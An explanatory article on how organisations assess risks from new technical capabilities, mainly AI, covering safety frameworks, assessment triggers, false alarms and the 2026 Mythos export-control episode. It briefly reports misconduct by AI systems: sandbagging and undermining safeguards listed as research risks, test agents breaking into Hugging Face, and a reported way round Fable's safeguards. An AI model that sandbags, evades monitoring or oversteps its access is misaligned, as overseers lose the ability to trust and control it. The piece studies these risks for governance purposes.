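# How organisations assess the risk of newly emerging technical capabilities

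## The basic terms and three ways to respond

Assessing the risk of a new technical capability means judging what harm could follow from something a technology has just become able to do, and what an organisation should do about it. Governments and companies have done this for gene editing, drones and strong encryption. Since 2023 much of the work has concerned artificial intelligence, because AI models gain abilities quickly and even their developers often cannot predict which ones. The methods mostly predate these models and come from computer security, safety engineering and research on expert judgement.

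Timing makes risk assessment hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act before good evidence exists, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. A company with a week to decide faces much the same dilemma.

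### Capability, hazard, threat and risk

A capability is something a technology can be made to do, whether or not anyone has yet done it. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, with or without intent, such as a wet floor or a program that deletes the wrong files. A threat is a possible cause of harm in which someone or something acts against what one wants to protect. Risk means the possible harms, together with how likely and severe each is.

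A cordless angle grinder, which any hardware shop sells, can cut through many bicycle locks in a minute or two. This is a capability, but it creates a risk of theft only if there is also a thief who has a grinder (an actor), a bicycle worth stealing (a target) and a way to cut the lock, ride off and sell the bicycle without getting caught (a path). The thief is a threat. The grinder is also a hazard to its owner, because the cutting disc can shatter and injure someone who intends no harm.

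In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to AI, describing capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A model's score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore one input to an estimate of risk. They object that most public estimates stop at such scores, without working out how attackers behave, which targets they would choose or how the harm would happen.

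Most official definitions describe risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues trace this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. They also cite Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. But the word has other uses, so two people can agree that "the risk is high" and mean different things. NIST's glossary entry *risk* collects definitions from the US standards institute's publications. One is "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. Another, from cryptography, is the highest acceptable chance that a forged message passes a check.

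For deliberate harm, a common formula comes from emergency planning, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency teaches it in a course page, FEMA's *Definition of Risk*:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For bicycles, threat can mean the number of attempted thefts, vulnerability the share of attempts that succeed, and consequence the loss from each theft. Because the formula multiplies these terms, the risk is zero if any of them is zero, as with the grinder in the shed. The formula is less reliable when the terms are treated as independent. Thieves who hear that a certain lock gives way easily will look for that lock, so greater vulnerability also increases the threat.

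### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the risk without the new capability. Uplift is how much the capability improves an actor's chance of causing a harm, compared with that baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bicycle thieves in a town make 100 attempts a year on good locks, and each theft costs the owner £500. If they succeed 20 times with bolt cutters and would succeed 80 times with cordless grinders, grinders raise the yearly loss from £10,000 to £40,000. If the easier thefts also attract new thieves and attempts double, the loss rises to £80,000, although the uplift to each thief is still 60 percentage points. A grinder gives no uplift to someone stealing an unlocked bicycle.

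So an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the comparison was and how many people would use the capability. AI developers choose different comparisons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), published by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes company policies in which OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Other companies, as Bengio and colleagues note, ask how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. This choice can change the result. A developer that compares each model only with those already on sale may find a small increase every time while the total keeps growing, whereas a baseline fixed in 2021 would show the total. There is also a case for the moving baseline, because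 withholding a model prevents little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

### A bank and an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that, with little human help, finds flaws in software and writes working exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break in. (Anthropic released a real model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, to a restricted set of customers in April 2026.) A regional bank hears about the model but has no access to it. The bank runs its own website and some ageing internal systems, and an outside vendor supplies the software that maintains its customers' accounts.

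Real banks have been in this position. *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) reported in May that a handful of the largest US lenders had access to Mythos and were passing on what they learned to smaller banks that had no access. Its unnamed sources said Mythos was good at combining several minor weaknesses into a serious one, which undermines the usual practice of letting low-scoring flaws wait. The sources described hundreds to thousands of flaws ranked low to moderate, and said banks were repairing in days what they might once have left for weeks, perhaps taking systems offline more often to do it. Cost also kept smaller banks out, because Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos as for the top model it offered more widely at the time.

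A regional bank also controls less of its own software than a large one. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk. By late May 2026, the European Central Bank had told the banks it supervises to speed up technology fixes, while US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

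The bank in the example must therefore decide for itself whether to bring its repairs forward and accept some outages, press its vendor for answers, disconnect an old system, or carry on as before. It does not know which of its programs have flaws that the model could find, or whether any criminal group can use such a model. Without an actor and a path, it cannot estimate the risk that the capability poses.

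The developer must decide whether to release the model to everyone, give it first to people who defend software so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them, or withhold it. Most of the possible losses would fall on others, including banks that have never dealt with the developer. Bengio and colleagues see this as a reason why companies may spend too little on preventing harm. The developer knows far more than the bank about what the model can do, but much less about what a successful attack on the bank would involve.

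### AI safety frameworks

Many large AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It usually centres on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Only nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take a stated action.

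Publication is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds similar duties in New York and Illinois laws. Several well-known developers still have no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, first recommends that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each publish a full one. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 and three more versions by May.

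### Three ways to respond

Ad hoc escalation means passing an alarming case up to senior people, who decide without a set procedure. At the bank, the head of IT security reads about the model on a Monday morning and calls the chief executive, and by the afternoon five people are on a call. They may pay for an emergency review, freeze all software changes or decide to wait, and a different group might have decided differently. Governments respond this way too. After the Mythos release, CSIS recounts, a White House that had opposed AI regulation briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. Escalation needs no preparation and can be used for cases that nobody foresaw.

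Deference means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons. The bank's chief executive cannot evaluate an AI model, so she follows a famous security researcher's advice from an interview, or worries less because another famous researcher calls the danger hype. Deference is often sensible, as when patients trust their surgeons. The regional bank is deferring if it copies a large bank's precautions because it assumes large banks know what they are doing, but it is using evidence if it tests its own systems for flaws that the large bank has reported.

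In routine threat modelling, staff answer the same questions each time to produce a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what means, and what stands in the way. The work starts when a condition fixed in advance, called a trigger, is met, so it does not depend on who happened to read the news. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta runs such exercises to anticipate misuse of its models, and Anthropic includes threat modelling in its standard for deploying higher-risk models. The routine takes staff time even when it produces nothing useful, and staff who follow a fixed set of questions can overlook a harm that none of the questions covers.

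Most organisations combine these responses. Under OpenAI's framework, staff develop a threat model for each category of dangerous capability, and a senior body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves it. The company's leadership can still override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scores its models from one to five for risk; a four needs the approval of a business unit's leader, and a five goes to an independent committee. Both companies escalate cases, but NVIDIA has decided in advance which cases go to whom, so its escalation is part of a routine. The regional bank could do something similar on a smaller scale, with a two-page threat model, a call to an outside expert about the one step its staff cannot judge, and a rule on when the board must be told. The combination can also be for show. If the chief executive decides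 first and staff then write a threat model to match, the bank has in practice only escalated the case.

### Six tests for comparing them

One can compare these responses on speed, accuracy, coverage of unfamiliar harms, consistency between cases, cost and accountability.

Speed is the time from the first news to a decision that someone carries out. A careful study that takes a month is of little use to a bank that has days to repair a flaw. Accuracy is how well the judgement of likelihood and severity fits the facts, and both false alarms and missed dangers reduce it. Accuracy is hard to check afterwards. If the bank repairs the flaw and no attack comes, the repair may have prevented one, or perhaps nobody was going to attack.

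Coverage is about whether a procedure catches harms that nobody listed in advance. Bengio and colleagues find that most safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The frameworks give less attention to unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images, though both are prominent risks, so a procedure can miss these even if it assesses the first group thoroughly. Consistency means that similar cases get similar answers, whoever assesses them. Structured methods do not guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, gives reproducible results, since the findings vary with who is on the team and what instructions they receive.

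Cost includes assessors' time and the outages, delays and lost uses that result from a cautious decision. Accountability is whether people who weren't involved in a decision can find out who made it and why, and can hold them responsible. Safety frameworks have so far done only moderately well on accountability. According to Bengio and colleagues, there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

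How much weight each test should get depends on the decision. The bank can give up some accuracy for speed, because if it takes a system offline unnecessarily, it can restore it the same afternoon. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so it has more reason to take its time.

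## What counts as a new capability and when to start an assessment

An ability counts as new if earlier systems lacked it, or had it too unreliably or expensively to matter. The risk also changes when an existing ability reaches people who never had it, even if no machine has improved. The bank would therefore be wrong to ignore the AI model in its case just because skilled people have found and exploited software flaws for decades.

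### Four kinds of novelty

The clearest case of a new capability is one that no earlier system had, but it is hard to tell when such a capability first appeared. Suppose a model has been on sale for eight months when a hobbyist connects it to a debugger and lets it work in steps, and it starts finding software flaws that it never found before. The model itself has not changed, so anyone could have found this ability in the first week with the same setup. An assessor who looks only at new releases would miss it. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows for this by treating the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

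Other abilities exist for years before they work often enough to be useful. If an attack has twenty independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of its attempts (0.9²⁰), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 82%. Whether this improvement counts as a new capability depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can try twenty times without anyone noticing has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once with the weaker model, so he already had the ability. If each failed attempt alerts the target, the more reliable model may be the first he can use.

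A fall in the price of an attack changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a search for flaws in one firm's systems costs a criminal £20,000 in specialists' time. A typical small firm yields £5,000, so nobody attacks small firms this way. If the search cost £200, thousands of small firms would become worth attacking, even with techniques that security staff have known for years. But a gang that expects to take £2 million from a bank could already afford the £20,000, so the lower price changes little for the bank unless the gang had been unable to find specialists.

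A model that is no better than a specialist can still bring a new capability if it makes the specialist's skill available to everyone. Tests that compare the model with specialists will not detect this change. Suppose 5,000 people have a dangerous skill and one in a thousand would misuse it, which is five people. If a model gives the skill to five million people and only one in ten thousand would misuse it, that is 500 people. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers this kind of novelty. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Access can also widen without any model improving, for example when a developer publishes a model that it had kept in-house.

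In the formula from emergency planning, a new or more reliable capability mostly raises vulnerability, the share of attacks that succeed. A lower price or wider access mostly raises the number of attacks, and testing the model alone cannot show that increase.

### Leaps and gradual change

In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school argues that lawmakers should concentrate on abilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few well-funded actors. His main examples are the design of pathogens by people without a state laboratory and cyberattacks that run without human direction. He considers AI-generated fake videos a continuation of older fakes, though more convincing and easier to make, and thinks existing law can deal with them after modest changes. He adds that broad AI rules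 burden small firms most, because they cannot afford compliance departments, and that many AI products, such as tutoring or scheduling software, create no new threat.

Lawmakers have limited time, and Frazier's argument gives them a way to decide how to use it. But it is hard to tell a new kind of capability from rapid improvement in an existing one. For example, AI systems can infer pregnancy from someone's purchases, or depression from how they write, even if the person has told nobody. Frazier thinks this breaks with what privacy law assumes, but grants that reasonable people might see only a stronger form of an old problem. He therefore offers his test as a guide, not a rigid classification.

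A capability can also become dangerous through a series of small improvements. Suppose each update lets a model find 20% more software flaws per day than the previous version, and the developer assesses an update only if the gain is at least 25%. No update qualifies, yet after ten of them the model finds about six times as many flaws (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If the developer instead compares each update with the last model it fully assessed, the second update qualifies, with a gain of 44%.

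OpenAI counts both kinds of change. Its "Critical" level covers abilities that create a "qualitatively new threat vector", while its "High" level covers those that significantly increase existing risks. Slow progress therefore counts once it reaches a fixed level, however many updates it took. Frazier's test is better suited to a legislature deciding where to make new law than to a developer deciding what to test.

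### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer cannot track every ability either. OpenAI chooses with five criteria, and a capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five:

- **Plausible:** one can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in death or grave injury for thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
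- **Net new:** nobody can bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 and without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. It is still developing threat models and tests for five other capabilities, called Research Categories: acting for long periods without human direction, sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use), replicating and surviving without help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons.

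"Plausible" is a low bar because it requires a path to harm but not a probability, though it still excludes any harm whose path nobody has thought of. "Net new" is broader than it sounds because the words about scale, actor and cost also cover existing abilities that have become cheap or available to new actors.

The severity bar excludes many harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that cost the regional bank and its customers $2 billion would meet that bar but fall far short of the older framework's. The requirement that harms be "instantaneous or irremediable" also excludes slow harms that people could repair in principle but may not repair in practice, such as a gradual loss of trust in photographs as evidence. In 2025 OpenAI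 dropped persuasion from the tracked list because it did not fit the criteria, and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

"Measurable" is the most doubtful of the five criteria, because a new risk seldom has a good test. OpenAI acknowledges that some Research Categories need more study before they can be measured rigorously. Nuclear weapons are on that list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, although few people doubt the harm would be severe. Sandbagging is also on the list, and a model that was good at it would make the tests for all the other categories less trustworthy.

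So the criterion keeps some of the newest risks off the tracked list. The reason is that without a test, a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders cannot check the developer's answer. The Research Categories are a partial remedy. Some of them add to the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model reaches "High" in a tracked category, but none has its own "High" and "Critical" levels.

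In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tracked hacking as a capability, but still had long unsupervised action and getting round safeguards on its research list. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite of the framework.

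The five criteria still appear to stand. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged its next model, Astra, by the existing framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, but announces no new criteria for choosing which risks to track. The larger change had come in May with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which OpenAI, for legal purposes, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, risks it cannot yet measure well. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and says the same of its risk levels for loss of control, apart from those for self-improvement.

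### What starts an assessment

Organisations also have to decide when to assess the capabilities they track. METR's comparison of safety frameworks shows the rules on timing as of December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR quotes, and OpenAI has added rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The simplest approach is to assess systems on a fixed schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests its systems every quarter for signs that people could lose control of them, and Microsoft checks its models at least every six months. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A schedule requires no judgement about when to test, and it can catch gradual changes that nobody noticed. But an ability that appears the day after a quarterly test may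 not be tested for three months. OpenAI also reviews its most capable models' reports every six months, but it need not update one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though that release could be delayed.

Developers can also use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide when to start an assessment. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, a full assessment was due when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one fully assessed, a measure that also credits better training methods. Naver brings its quarterly test forward if performance rises sixfold, and uses compute as an indicator of performance. A developer knows its compute budget before training ends, so it can plan the assessment early. But compute is a poor guide to improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning or better tools.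 Anthropic therefore also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements of this kind, explaining that it had no metric for their effect. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses a benchmark score as its trigger. Once a model gets more than half the answers right on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, the company must put a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before going much further. Anyone can check whether a score has passed 50%, although the score may vary with the test set-up. However, a programming score is little help in judging a model's knowledge of biology, and the trigger can't be used to distinguish between new models once they all pass 50%.

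Some policies compare a model with another one. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have judged clearly below it. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but any mistake in the outside model's assessment carries over to G42's, and if G42 does not check the reasons behind that assessment, it comes close to simply deferring to the evaluators. OpenAI extends its framework to small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which it can only notice if it already tests small updates.

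All these triggers require access to the model. The regional bank has no access, so it must rely on a date and on outside reports, such as a warning from its software vendor. Developers use outside reports too, and OpenAI lists users, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident. These reports cannot cover what outsiders don't see, including models that a developer uses only internally, and they are probably more common for companies that journalists already follow. The bank must also decide in advance which reports will start an assessment. It could use "any warning from a vendor whose software we run", but a criterion as vague as "anything that worries the head of IT" would lead back to ad hoc escalation.

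An incident is strong evidence that a path to harm exists, and both the EU's Code and OpenAI treat a serious one as a reason to reassess the risk. But an assessment prompted by an incident comes too late for the first victim, and some harms are never recognised as incidents because nobody traces them to the technology. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then extended the monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

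Most developers also assess a model before they release it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Because this requirement doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, the law also requires them to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. On 7 August, before any release of Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever it used tools. OpenAI confirmed the finding more than three weeks later.

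### False alarms

Each trigger misses different cases, so an organisation may want to use several and make them all sensitive. However, this produces many false alarms.

Suppose a developer makes 200 updates a year, of which four add a dangerous capability. Its trigger for starting an assessment catches 90% of the dangerous updates and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. In an average year it flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous updates and 196 × 0.1 = 19.6 harmless ones, so only about one flagged update in six is dangerous. Most of the alarms are false because there are 49 harmless updates for every dangerous one.

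If a developer adds a second trigger that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the developer can act when either trigger fires or only when both do.

| Rule | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Dangerous updates missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 3.6 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Either of two | 3.96 | 37.2 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Both of two | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 62% |

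Starting an assessment when either trigger fires almost eliminates misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to fire removes most of the false alarms but doubles the misses. In practice, a second trigger usually changes the error rates less than the table suggests, because real triggers tend to be wrong in the same cases. An ability that stays hidden in one test may stay hidden in another.

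If a full assessment takes 30 staff-days, responding to the single trigger's alarms would take about 700 staff-days a year, nearly 600 of them spent on harmless updates. Few organisations would keep that up. They would make the trigger less sensitive, or staff would begin to skim. A trigger should therefore start with a short check to rule out danger where possible. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, compares the results with levels fixed in advance, and orders a "deep dive" if its Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence. Microsoft and G42 also begin with a quick check, and the EU's Code provides for "lighter-touch" tests between full assessments. As OpenAI notes, some of these tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has crossed one.

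A low-effort first check can also end up being the only one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

A first look also doesn't help with the dangerous updates that set off no alarm, which number 0.4 a year, or about two every five years. Randomly checking a few of the year's 177 or so unflagged updates would hardly ever find them. Scheduled assessments work better because the dangerous ability will usually still be in the model at the next one.

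## Ad hoc escalation

An organisation that hasn't decided in advance what should trigger a risk assessment still reacts to alarming news, because whoever hears it first usually tells someone more senior. In this ad hoc escalation, the people assessing the risk have no set method, and whoever is senior and available makes the decision.

The regional bank's Monday call has all three. It began because someone happened to read something, and the people on it discuss whatever occurs to them, so they may not think to ask the software vendor about flaws. The chief executive decides because she is in the office. If she had been on holiday, the finance director might have decided instead, and he might have worried more about the cost of an outage.

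An emergency plan can be as fast as ad hoc escalation, so speed doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose the bank has a plan for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Under the plan, the engineer on duty may disconnect the payment system without asking anyone, and then phones the people on a list. This is probably faster than the Monday call, because nobody has to work out who may decide. The law firm Covington, advising companies on AI-enabled attacks, recommends plans that cover the first assessment, quick containment and escalation within the company while the facts are still unclear. It also suggests that staff rehearse them on invented incidents. A case can therefore go to the top under a plan, and the escalation is ad hoc only if people make up the route and the questions as they go.

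### The Mythos announcement and the June order

The US government's response to Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented recent example. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to the company's own account, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell summarises in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of severe, previously unknown software flaws, and developers had repaired less than 1% of them. Engineers without security training had asked it to look for flaws overnight and found a working exploit in the morning, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before others built similar models.

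On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which was among the first firms with access to Mythos, could not attend.

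Anthropic had briefed senior members of the government before the release, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The timing of the meeting was partly luck, as many of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. Regulators consider every bank that was represented important to the whole financial system, so a regional bank would have learned of the warning from the news. By Friday the Bank of Canada had also met with Canada's large banks.

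Over the next two months the White House changed course more than once. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. In late May the administration abruptly postponed signing a milder order (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June he signed a text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

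The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licences for new models. It also told officials to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and to help operators such as community banks and rural hospitals get AI tools for defence.

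This was an attempt to replace ad hoc escalation with a routine. It called for a threshold, named the person who would apply it, and limited how long the government could take. But the next alarming case came in June, before the 1 August deadline.

### The restrictions of June

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to the April model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, for a smaller set of customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

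*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that an unnamed US company had told senior officials that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

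Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. On 30 June Commerce lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models had been offline for 18 days.

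Later accounts often compress these events. *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), by Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that less than two weeks after the June order the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. The primary documents and wire reports describe narrower limits, and the limit on OpenAI's model came more than three weeks after the order.

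| Model | Who could use it | On what basis | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations at first | Anthropic's own decision | Anthropic later announced access for about 150 more |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody from 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreign nationals; Anthropic switched it off for all | 30 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody from 12 June, trusted partners from 26 June | The same letter, with an exemption later | 30 June |
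| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations from 26 June | The government's request | End of June, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins |

The June letter did not target the April model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says all its other models stayed available. OpenAI's case also differs legally. OpenAI wrote that it was acting at the government's request and cited no legal order, although some press reports call the government's intervention a directive. The figure of about 20 customers comes from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials approved these customers case by case, according to a report by The Information that Kundu cites in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government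 picking the customers.

### The legal basis

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions of export law. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

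Reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, says the letter warned of this risk. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both news agencies had seen copies of the letter, and their accounts are compatible. The letter repeated the legal test, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

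According to the same essay, the law probably does not reach this far. The rule about military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Export law also controls the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code, but someone who uses an AI model over the internet receives only its answers and does not see its code or weights (the numbers learned in training). Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote access to software as an export, and that a bill in Congress would give the department the power it relied on in the letter. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the requirement.

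An export licence was also an odd remedy for the reported problem. If a trick for getting round Fable's safeguards was dangerous, an American criminal could misuse it too, but the letter did not require a licence for Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Officials had no procedure designed for the case, so they used an existing power whose limits came from trade law.

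### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, mostly had not.

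The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review or whether one had taken place. It appears to have stayed unpublished into December. By then the administration had turned to a one-page accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls and audits. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

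The government may now treat similar models alike, but nobody outside it can check. People who have not read the framework cannot tell whether officials followed it or improvised a decision. A small developer cannot look up the threshold to see whether its next model counts as a covered frontier model, although the order lets it ask the government.

### The case for escalation

The argument for escalating case by case has three premises. A new capability fits no existing template, so a prepared procedure will contain the wrong questions. Senior people can mobilise money, staff and other organisations in ways their subordinates can't. Delay is dangerous, because attackers may get the capability while analysts are still writing their assessment. If all this is true, an organisation does best to put the case before its leaders at once.

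The second and third premises support an emergency plan just as well, since a plan can also send a case to an organisation's leaders within the hour. The argument against preparation therefore depends on the first premise, which the Mythos episode only partly supports. The banks faced a new capability but could use existing remedies. Sullivan & Cromwell said that none of the measures it recommended to its clients was new. The government had no law written for taking a dangerous model off the market, but it could have foreseen this gap because AI developers' own safety frameworks already listed cyberattacks among the main dangers. Nobody needed to predict Mythos to write a procedure for "a model that greatly helps attackers" that set out who would test such a model and what evidence would justify a restriction.

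The episode best supports the second premise. A junior analyst with an excellent threat model could not have gathered the heads of five major banks on the day of the announcement, and Lutnick's letter ended access to two models worldwide within hours. However, people with that power can carry out a mistaken decision just as quickly. The response also reached banks unevenly, as those at the meeting had large security departments of their own, while community banks were not mentioned until the June order.

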